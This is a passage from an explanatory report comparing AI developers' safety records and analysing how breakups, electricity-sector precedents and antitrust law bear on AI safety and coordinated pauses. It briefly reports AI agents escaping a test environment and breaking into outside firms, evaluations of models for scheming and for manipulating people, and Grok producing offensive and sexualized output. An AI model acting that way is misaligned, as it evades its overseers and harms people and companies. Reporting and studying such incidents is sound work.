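The frameworks differ more in who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews risks. The experts also couldn't tell which body at Google could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's doesn't specify who decides. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its policy and has promised outside reviews of its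 risk reports.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making the promise depend on what rivals do. Google and Meta are integrated companies and the other two are independent, so neither kind of ownership kept the promises from being weakened.

Outside testing is easier to compare because the institute asked each company who had tested its model and for how long. The table combines the companies' answers with what they published.

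| Company and model | Outside testers before release | Longest access | Finished before wide use inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | American and British government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | 2 to 3 weeks | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | British government institute | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated |
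| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Not stated | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI used the most testers with no financial ties to it, but they finished only after many of its employees had begun using the model. That order is risky because a model that can hack or sabotage research could do so inside the company before anyone outside has examined it. Meta's testers finished before many of its employees began using its model. Anthropic has the best overall grade but named only one outside tester for its model.

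Some of these testers are not very independent. Meta owns 49 percent of Scale AI, one of the companies that tested Muse Spark. Google pays its testers, and OpenAI offers to pay, although both companies say the money doesn't depend on the results. Google writes its own summary of what the testers found. OpenAI lets some testers publish their findings but first reviews anything about the period before release.

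No company in the index hired independent experts to check whether its own safety tests were sound, and none ran a human uplift trial on the model graded for the index. In such a trial, one group attempts a dangerous task with the AI and another attempts it without, so researchers can measure how much the AI helps.

The independents were more open about their whistleblowing policies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, while Google and Meta shared some details with the institute. But OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google says in its framework that it aims to share such information with governments.

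### Late reports and hurried tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking an international safety promise it had made in Seoul the year before.

Like Google, OpenAI and xAI fell short that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without any such report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card six weeks later. People were using these models while outsiders had no way to judge whether the companies had tested them properly.

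OpenAI also shortened its tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, while some testers of the newer o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Some testers later had two to three weeks with GPT-5.5, which was longer than for o3 but still far less than six months. Google's longest testing period was about the same as that for GPT-5.5, which suggests that competition between the companies influences testing time more than ownership does.

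xAI has the worst record of visible failures. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. xAI released Grok 4 the next day, then apologized later that week and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions. The sexualized images of women and children followed less than six months later. The institute's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The most alarming incident, however, involved OpenAI, an independent developer. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's C grade doesn't reflect the incident because the index's evidence ends in June.

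OpenAI and Google have both published unflattering findings about their own models, some of which the Future of Life Institute collected for its experts. In internal tests, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned (inclined to act against people's intentions) than earlier models, but saw no evidence of severe misbehavior. Apollo Research, an outside tester, didn't find that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison.

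Google tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate people in an experiment. The model changed participants' beliefs more effectively than a comparison without AI. It did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro and did not reach Google's alert threshold.

Such disclosures make safety records hard to compare, because a company that never ran the tests would have no problems to report. OpenAI and Google found theirs by looking for them, and other developers can learn from what they published.

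### How far apart the groups are

The two independents average 2.47 on the index, while Google, Meta and xAI average 1.33. The gap of 1.14 points is more than a full letter grade. But the integrated companies' scores span 1.36 points, from Google's 2.01 to xAI's 0.65. Google's score is also closer to OpenAI's than Anthropic's is.

The gap shrinks when the comparison includes companies outside the United States. Mistral, a French independent developer, came last with 0.33. Two of the three Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek (0.47) and Z.ai (0.88), mainly develop models. The third, Alibaba Cloud (0.87), counts as integrated because it belongs to a group with large shopping and cloud businesses.

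| Companies compared | Average of independents | Average of integrated companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American developers | 2.47 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| The same five and Mistral | 1.76 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| All nine | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.11 |

Whether a developer is integrated or independent accounts for 61 percent of the variation in scores among the five American developers, but even dividing them at random into groups of two and three would account for 25 percent on average. Among all nine companies, ownership accounts for less than 1 percent.

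The Chinese companies could arguably be left out because they work under different laws and have less reason to publish voluntary promises. Leaving out Mistral is harder to justify because, like OpenAI and Anthropic, it is a Western company that mainly develops models.

Even the American comparison could be a coincidence. If ownership made no difference, the two independents would still take the top two places among five companies one time in ten. If Microsoft and Amazon joined the index and both scored below OpenAI, that chance would fall to one in 21. But those two might score low only because they had put less work into testing, as their models weren't at the frontier.

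The institute doesn't publish the experts' individual grades, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google reflects general agreement or one generous expert. The experts also knew which company they were grading, so its reputation may have influenced them.

### Disclosure, founders and investors

Companies get higher ratings for publishing more. The Future of Life Institute can't verify most of what companies report, so a careful company that publishes little gets a poor grade. Dropping the information-sharing grades would still leave a gap of about 1.1 points between the American independents and integrated companies, but the grades in the other areas also rely heavily on companies' own documents.

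Testing models directly avoids much of this problem. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested four models' safeguards against misuse under identical conditions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while Google's and xAI's did not, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This is probably the best evidence that the independents' lead extends beyond documentation. But the test covers only four companies and one kind of safety, and Google's model was older than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

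Companies with more capable models also tend to get higher safety grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three, in that order, on both the institute's safety index and Artificial Analysis's capability index. A company with a leading model has more dangerous abilities to test for, and governments and journalists watch it more closely. This could explain why Google resembles OpenAI more than it resembles Meta or xAI.

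Founders' beliefs are another possible explanation. Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded Anthropic, and DeepMind's founders discussed the dangers of advanced AI before Google bought the laboratory. Mistral's leaders, by contrast, regularly play down the risks of frontier AI, according to the institute's experts. But beliefs alone are not enough. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and supported a proposed safety law in California, yet his company got an F.

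Amazon, Google and Microsoft also help pay for the independents' safety work through their investments, so the two groups aren't fully separate. If a breakup law ended those investments, the independents' current grades would be a poor guide to how they would behave with less money.

### xAI before and after SpaceX

Following one company through a change of owner would avoid many of these problems, because its founders and history stay the same. xAI is the closest example. It scored 1.23 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, ahead of Meta. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and by July 2026 xAI's score had fallen to 0.65. The other four American developers gained 0.18 points on average over the same 12 months.

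The timing seems to fit. xAI still had a D in the December 2025 edition, for which the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until November 8. SpaceX bought xAI after that date but before evidence collection for the next edition ended in June 2026.

But people began using Grok to make sexualized images in December, before the purchase. The institute had also added an indicator for serious incidents to the current-harms area, so a scandal like this now affected a company's score more directly. The scandal can't explain the whole fall, since current harms make up only a sixth of the score. Raising xAI's grade in that area from an F to a C would add at most 0.33 points, for a total of 0.98, still below the 1.23 it had a year earlier.

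Another possible reason is that xAI didn't return the institute's questionnaire, for the first time since the index began. Without its answers, the experts had less evidence of anything it was doing well, so its grades could have fallen even if its safety work hadn't changed.

xAI was already integrated before SpaceX bought it, since it owned X and ran its own data centers, and Musk controlled it before and after the purchase. The fall in its score might reflect worse management or less openness, but it isn't evidence of what happens when an independent developer becomes part of an integrated company.

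Google is no better as a test case, because the index first came out in 2024, ten years after Google bought DeepMind. The institute's next edition could show whether moving DeepMind's responsibility team in August 2026 affected its grades, but that would be evidence about management inside an integrated company, not about the effect of separation.

Ownership therefore seems to explain little of how carefully a developer behaves, although an effect of about a quarter of a point, roughly the difference between Google and OpenAI, would be impossible to detect with so few companies. If Google spun off DeepMind, the laboratory would probably keep its safety framework and most of its researchers, so its practices would be unlikely to change much at first. Any later change would depend more on who managed the laboratory and whether it could still afford safety work.

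## How separation changes safety spending, with evidence from electricity

Even a laboratory with plenty of money may do less safety work if other companies get much of the benefit. Economists call this a split incentive. A landlord who pays for insulation, for example, gets little back if the tenant pays the heating bill. After a vertical separation, one company would pay to make an AI model safer, but most of the complaints and lawsuits this prevented would have fallen on the companies that put the model into their products.

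Suppose a fix to Gemini costs $10 million and would save Google's search business $16 million in expected losses from bad answers. Google would make the fix because it owns both Gemini and the search business. If DeepMind were a separate company and could charge Google for only half of the saving, it would not make the fix, because it would get $8 million for $10 million of work.

A contract could solve this. If Google promised $12 million for the fix, both companies would gain. But Google would need to check that the fix worked, which is easier for wrong answers than for a hidden tendency to deceive. The problem also shrinks as a developer gains customers. With ten customers that each saved $16 million, DeepMind could collect $80 million for the same work.

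### One provider and several customers

Tsoy (2026) models this mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which would cost the agency money or damage its reputation.

The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for travelers. The provider pays nothing when a chatbot misbehaves, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

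The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the whole industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, although for the industry it is only a transfer. In Tsoy's model, a reduction in one agency's costs is worth more to that agency than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*),

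where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With a *γ* of one half, the factor is 1.33 for two agencies and 2.33 for five. This is excessive only from the point of view of the industry's profits, and travelers might be glad of it. Adding agencies doesn't make each of them spend more, though. Each one sells less as the market gets more crowded, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents.

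The provider may spend too little because it has to share the benefit. If customers pay by subscription, the provider's share depends on its bargaining power, and equal bargaining power gives it half. When the agencies also do some safety work, the provider collects only a fraction of the data that would be best for the industry. That fraction is the provider's share raised to the power 1/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* measures how well its general data works for the agencies' particular tasks. If the share and *ρ* are both one half, the provider collects a quarter of the ideal amount.

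The chatbots don't become less safe in this case, because the agencies make up the whole shortfall. But every agency has to repeat work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the agencies do no safety work, the provider alone determines how safe the chatbots are, and the level it chooses can be higher or lower than is best for the industry.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where customers would be least able to compensate for a careless provider. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't do much about a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. It would also lose little if a stranger got that information through another company's product.

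Tsoy suggests in an appendix that having several providers would reduce their fees without changing anyone's safety spending. If that is right, a horizontal breakup wouldn't harm everyday safety, but Tsoy only sketches the argument, and the providers in the theory don't race to release new models. Tsoy also doesn't model a provider that owns one of its customers, as Google does, so the theory can't show how much would change if Google sold DeepMind. Electricity offers some evidence, because American states split up companies that had both made and delivered power for most of a century.

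### Separating power plants from networks

A traditional American electric utility owned power plants, the high-voltage lines that carried power across a region, and the local wires that delivered it to homes. It had a monopoly in its area, and a state commission set its prices high enough to cover its costs plus a reasonable profit. *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution* (Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt, 2008) describes how this arrangement ended.

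A 1992 federal law was meant to let independent power producers compete with the utilities. The producers needed the utilities' lines to reach customers, and the utilities often obstructed their access. In 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered utilities to run their plants and lines as separate units inside the same company, with separate prices for using the lines. Utilities still managed to favor their own plants, so in 1999 the regulator tried to move control of the lines to independent organizations. This is a discouraging precedent for any rule that would let Google keep both its cloud and Gemini as long as it treated rival developers equally.

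Many states went further and got utilities to sell their power plants. New Hampshire and Connecticut required it. Elsewhere, utilities agreed to sell in exchange for concessions such as permission to merge. Between 1992 and 2000, utilities sold about 300 plants or transferred them to unregulated subsidiaries. Those plants made up 22 percent of the country's generating capacity.

Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 US nuclear reactors, mostly to companies that specialized in running power plants. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared these reactors' output before and after the sales with the output of reactors that utilities kept. They found that performance improved by about 10 percent, mainly because the new owners shortened shutdowns for refueling or repairs.

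The new owners had a strong reason to hurry. Under the old rules, a utility with a broken reactor replaced the lost output with more expensive power and usually passed the cost on to its customers. After a sale, the owner bore the loss of revenue. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker 2011) puts the profit from one more hour of operation at a typical plant at about $120,000, or nearly $3 million a day.

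### Safety at the reactors that changed hands

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had worried that an owner losing $3 million a day might put off repairs or keep a damaged reactor running. The full results in Hausman's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), are less conclusive than this finding suggests.

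She used records on all 103 reactors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees reactor safety. Safety was improving across the country, so she measured how much more it improved at reactors that changed hands than at the others. State electricity laws largely determined which reactors utilities sold, and the two groups had similar safety records before the sales. This makes it less likely that buyers simply picked the safest plants.

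| Event | Estimated change after a sale | Estimated change for the same amount of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

The last column adjusts for the reactors running more after the sales, which gave more opportunities for something to go wrong. People who live near a reactor care about the total number of accidents, so the middle column matters more to them. None of the estimates in that column is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Hausman could rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent in unplanned shutdowns and power changes. Fires are so rare, at about one per reactor every 14 years, that the data are compatible with an increase of 25 percent.

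Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the evidence on unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the earlier data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which wasn't significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. So there is little sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous, and only weak evidence that they made them safer.

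Hausman also checked whether the new owners were hiding problems. The regulator penalizes companies that withhold information or punish workers who raise safety concerns. Both kinds of violation were less common after the sales, although both were too rare for this to be strong evidence.

Her explanation for the good record is that much of the maintenance that keeps a reactor safe also keeps it running. A faulty pump is dangerous and can force a shutdown, so an owner that wants to sell electricity will fix it. Guarding a reactor against attackers and storing its used fuel safely don't produce electricity, so an owner has much less reason to spend money on them unless the regulator checks. AI developers are in a similar position with safety work that their customers don't notice.

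It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from separation. The sales changed both who owned the reactors and how the owners earned money, and Hausman couldn't tell the two effects apart. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram were able to compare these effects at other power plants, in a study that Kwoka and colleagues describe. Plants that utilities sold used about 2 percent less fuel for the same output, but plants that utilities kept improved by about as much when regulators let the utilities profit from running them better. Bushnell and Wolfram concluded that the incentives, rather than the change of owner, caused the improvement.

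### Costs and outages on local networks

Kwoka and colleagues studied how selling power plants affected the cost of running local networks at 73 utilities from 1994 to 2003. Of these, 28 sold most of their plants and became companies that mostly delivered other companies' electricity. Eight of the 28 sold because a state required it. The researchers scored each utility by comparing its spending with the least that similar utilities spent to deliver as much electricity, to as many customers, over as many miles of line.

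Utilities that sold their plants voluntarily or as part of a deal did about as well as before. The eight that had to sell became about 4 percent less efficient compared with utilities that kept their plants, but this estimate was statistically uncertain. In an analysis of those eight alone, efficiency fell by about 20 percent from the second year after the sale. This estimate is statistically stronger, but it rests on only eight companies and has no comparison group.

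Utilities may have resisted selling plants or lines where separating them would do the most damage. A company that owns both can schedule repairs on them together and pass information between them quickly. An integrated AI company has a similar advantage because its product teams can tell its laboratory about misuse as it happens. A separate DeepMind would need Google's agreement to see those reports.

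The gains may have outweighed such losses for the electricity system as a whole. Triebs and co-authors (2024) found that separation and competition together reduced waste, though the size of the reduction depended on how they modeled the industry.

None of this measures safety or reliability directly. A network company that stopped trimming trees would look more efficient until a storm blew branches onto its lines. After several prominent American outages in 1999, a Department of Energy team asked whether existing rules were adequate for companies that deliver electricity, according to the consultancy PEG. *Acting on Performance-Based* (2000), an article in The Electricity Journal, raised the possibility that outages were symptoms of cost cutting that regulators had missed while focusing on restructuring power markets.

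The way regulators paid network companies seems to have affected outages. In a 2010 study of 78 American utilities, Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka found longer outages where regulators let utilities keep the money they saved by cutting costs. Service quality standards offset this effect. Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (*Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, 2023) found that outages in Latin America and the Caribbean became 45 percent less frequent, and total time without power fell by 40 percent, after regulators gave distributors financial incentives to prevent outages.

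### Failures in Texas and at Hatfield

Texas carried separation unusually far. A 1999 law made most of its large utilities split their power plants, lines and retail sales into separate companies. In February 2021 a severe winter storm froze equipment at power plants and gas wells just as people turned up their heating. Early on February 15 the grid operator ordered network companies to cut power to customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths.

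No company had a duty to make sure enough plants could run in such cold. A similar storm had caused blackouts in 2011, and federal investigators had recommended better protection against freezing, but Texas let each owner decide how much to do. Texas paid plants only for the electricity they sold, while some other American markets also pay them for being available.

Owners still had some reason to prepare, because the price of electricity could rise to $9,000 a megawatt-hour in a shortage. A 300-megawatt plant that ran for three days at that price would take in about $194 million. But an owner had to pay for the preparations years before a storm that might never come. A gas plant that had protected all its own equipment would also earn nothing if its supplier's wells froze, and the supplier had little reason to protect its wells for the sake of the plant's profits. Some network companies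 cut off power to gas facilities that supplied power plants, because nobody had told them that those customers were essential.

Separation wasn't solely to blame, though. Most Texas utilities had bought gas from other companies long before 1999, so separation didn't create the division between wells and power plants. In December 1989, when the utilities were still integrated, plants also froze and Texans had rolling blackouts. In December 2022, another winter storm forced blackouts at Duke Energy in the Carolinas, an integrated utility, and at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns both power plants and high-voltage lines. Texas also had few connections to neighboring grids, so it couldn't import much power when its own plants failed.

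El Paso Electric, an integrated utility in far west Texas outside the state's main grid, is a small piece of evidence for the other side. Several of its plants failed in the 2011 storm. It then spent money protecting its equipment, and very few of its customers lost power in 2021. The company could expect to recover this spending through the prices that regulators set, which most Texas power plants couldn't.

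Britain separated its railways in 1994, when a new company, Railtrack, took over the track and other companies began taking over the trains and maintenance. On October 17, 2000, a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor had known about the cracks, and a replacement rail had been lying beside the track for months. Many people blamed the division of responsibility, but Andrew Evans, a statistician of transport safety, compared accidents after privatization with the trend in earlier decades and found no evidence that privatization had made the railways more dangerous. Accidents had continued to fall, and there were generally fewer than expected from the earlier trend. Hatfield shows how separate companies can fail to act on a known danger, but the integrated company they replaced, British Rail, also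 had fatal accidents.

### From reactors to AI models

The nuclear record is the most encouraging evidence for separation, but it depends on a regulator that stayed in place throughout. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations inspectors at reactors and can order an unsafe one to shut down, whoever owns it. Hausman (2014) wrote in an article for the London School of Economics that her explanation relies heavily on this power, and that the result might not hold under weaker rules. The United States has no AI regulator with comparable powers. Jayapal's framework would create one while separating the companies, which is closer to what happened with reactors than a breakup alone would be.

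Much of the improvement at reactors probably came from ending a system in which customers paid for an owner's mistakes. No regulator guarantees Google's profits, so separating DeepMind wouldn't change incentives in the same way.

Reactor owners also weren't racing. Electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from, and a reactor, once built, is so cheap to run that its owner can sell everything it produces. A week of repairs costs the owner a week's revenue, but customers don't leave for a better reactor. An AI developer that delays a model by a month may lose customers for much longer. The sales didn't add competing reactors either. Most utilities had owned one or two, and by 2012 the three largest companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. The evidence therefore bears on vertical separation but hardly at all on splitting one developer into two.

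The law also protected accident victims if a plant was sold to a company with less money. In 2010, every plant had to carry $375 million of private insurance. After a serious accident at any plant, all owners would have had to contribute about $112 million for each of their reactors, or more than $11 billion across all 104 reactors. The same rules applied to large utilities and new specialists, and owners had to show in advance that they could pay. A separate DeepMind would have no such fund to compensate victims unless Congress created one.

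Hausman warned that an owner about to close a reactor might skip repairs, because it would have no future profits to protect. A developer running out of money would have the same reason to skip safety work, and millions of people could still be using its models.

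## Whether more developers makes safety agreements harder to reach

A developer that would lose too much by delaying a model alone might delay it if its rivals did the same. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and asks why such coordination is so difficult. A breakup could make coordination harder if it added a developer whose consent the others needed.

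### What each additional company changes

Every company in an agreement has to accept the terms, and then either trust the others or check that they comply. A larger group has more members who might refuse or cheat. Cheating is also more profitable, because a company that breaks the agreement can take customers from more rivals.

Economists usually study this with companies that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. In the simplest textbook market, *n* identical companies split the sales equally, and the price falls in a straight line as they produce more. A company that secretly breaks the agreement multiplies its profit by

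(*n* + 1)²/(4*n*).

The last column below assumes that each company independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing.

| Companies | Pairs that might check on each other | Extra profit from cheating | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13% | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 73% |
| 4 | 6 | 56% | 66% |
| 5 | 10 | 80% | 59% |
| 6 | 15 | 104% | 53% |

A cheater also has to expect retaliation. If the others respond by competing normally forever, cheating doesn't pay as long as a dollar of next year's profit is worth at least 53 cents today with two companies, 64 cents with five and 67 cents with six. In theory, then, patient companies could keep an agreement going at any of these sizes.

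People find it much harder to cooperate in larger groups. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had participants play companies that repeatedly chose how much to produce, in markets of two to five companies. The players couldn't talk to each other. Some pairs cooperated by holding production down. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for companies that don't cooperate. Groups of four and five never cooperated, and some produced so much that they made hardly any profit.

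The industry has five frontier developers, and cooperation without communication failed at that size in the experiment, so a sixth might change little. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count as frontier developers, a fourth could matter more, though even groups of three cooperated poorly.

Communication makes cooperation much easier. In a 2012 experiment on price setting, Miguel Fonseca and Normann let some players talk to each other, which raised profits in groups of every size, most of all in medium-sized ones. The players kept cooperating after the researchers stopped the conversations. So the number of developers probably matters less if they can meet and discuss terms, which makes the law on such meetings important. Neither experiment included a disaster that could ruin everyone, which would give players another reason to hold back.

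### Pausing without a contract

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, adds the risk of that disaster. Two companies choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the more capable company gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time.

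Let *k* be the yearly growth in each company's profits if both race, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If both companies slow down to match safety research, they give up (1 − *g*)*k* of growth a year. Slowing down together is better for them only if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds that amount. For example, if racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half speed, the risk must exceed roughly 5 percent a year.

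At low risk, both companies race. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Racing stops being a stable outcome only at high risk. Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier. A developer that needed revenue urgently after losing its parent company would be less patient, so a breakup could make restraint harder even if the number of companies that had to agree stayed the same.

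Companies hold back in this model because each can see when the other speeds up, and can respond. But real developers use AI systems internally before releasing them, so rivals may not see their progress right away. If progress stays hidden for six months, a company that cheats can get six months ahead before anyone reacts, and the temptation to cheat grows with the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that a company that stops can't start again. Suppose one company has stopped, and each further month of racing would add 3 percent to the other's future profits. The other keeps going while a month carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, and stops once the risk reaches 3 percent. If both companies are still racing at that point, either can stop, knowing that the other will then be alone and will immediately stop too. So neither races past that point.

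Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument works for any number of developers. The last one still racing would stop. The second-last knows this, so it would stop too, and so on back to the first. If all developers could see each other's progress and trusted each other to act sensibly, adding another wouldn't prevent a pause.

The result depends heavily on those conditions. If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may all keep going until there is a disaster. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop, and it always happens when trust is too low. Faster detection can even backfire at middling levels of trust, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

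Fudenberg and Koh study delay and distrust with only two companies. More companies would probably make distrust worse, because each one adds another rival that might never stop.

Vertical separation could make developers easier to monitor. If DeepMind were separate from Google and rented its chips, the rental records would make a training run harder to hide. That might help a safety agreement more than a sixth developer would hurt it.

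### Pacing the Frontier

Developers began asking publicly for a joint slowdown in June 2026, when Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic wanted companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what would start and end a pause and who would decide. It thought pausing alone would only change who was in front.

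The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. They asked the American government to support international work on the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety signed.

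Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement officially. Meta was divided, with its chief scientist signing on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg said rival laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". This somewhat supports the claim that laboratories could agree more easily than the technology giants that own them. But Elon Musk, whose company is integrated, responded favorably to a more detailed proposal that Amodei made in September, so a leader's views may matter more than what else the company owns.

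*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that they could check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

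Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the people asking for a slowdown ran the companies and "could just stop." *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic partly answered him on November 30. It said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the company chose a much shorter wait for itself than it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

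### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. An agreement between competing AI developers to pause development looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

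Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has assessed different kinds of cooperation. His analysis of pauses builds on Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and notify other developers, who would stop work on similar models until they had a solution.

| Joint action | Legal position |
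|---|---|
| Sharing information on cyberattacks | A 2015 law exempts it |
| Joint safety research and testing | Courts would probably weigh benefits against harms |
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a contract with one auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but uncertain |
| Developers agree directly to pause | Courts might condemn it automatically |
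| A law requires developers to pause | Obeying it isn't a conspiracy |

A written commitment, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also create the legal problem by helping to prove that competitors had made an agreement.

Arguing that the pause made people safer might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

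In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company can't illegally conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. Two teams inside Google DeepMind can therefore agree to slow down without antitrust risk. If a court ordered a horizontal breakup that put those teams into competing companies, the same agreement could be illegal. Vertically separating DeepMind from Google's cloud business would have less effect, because the two would be customer and supplier, and courts usually weigh the merits of agreements between such companies.

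A federal law already encourages some joint research by limiting damages and guaranteeing that courts will consider the benefits. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the law excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which explains how the department views a particular plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them.

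Uncertainty may already limit how developers cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has done

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a standing organization for safety cooperation. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information voluntarily. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the sharing works, so it's hard to tell how much useful information members share.

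The forum reached this agreement after growing from four members to six, which suggests that six companies can cooperate in modest ways. Each member can gain from learning about a new method of attack, and none has to delay a product. A pause would require much more of them. Felstead thinks direct arrangements between laboratories could also include binding commitments, which the forum's voluntary sharing lacks.

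Four of the forum's six members are integrated companies. If a separation law made Amazon and Microsoft give up their models, they might have no reason to stay, and an independent DeepMind could take Google's place, which would leave four members. The forum also doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer, and a breakup wouldn't change that.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

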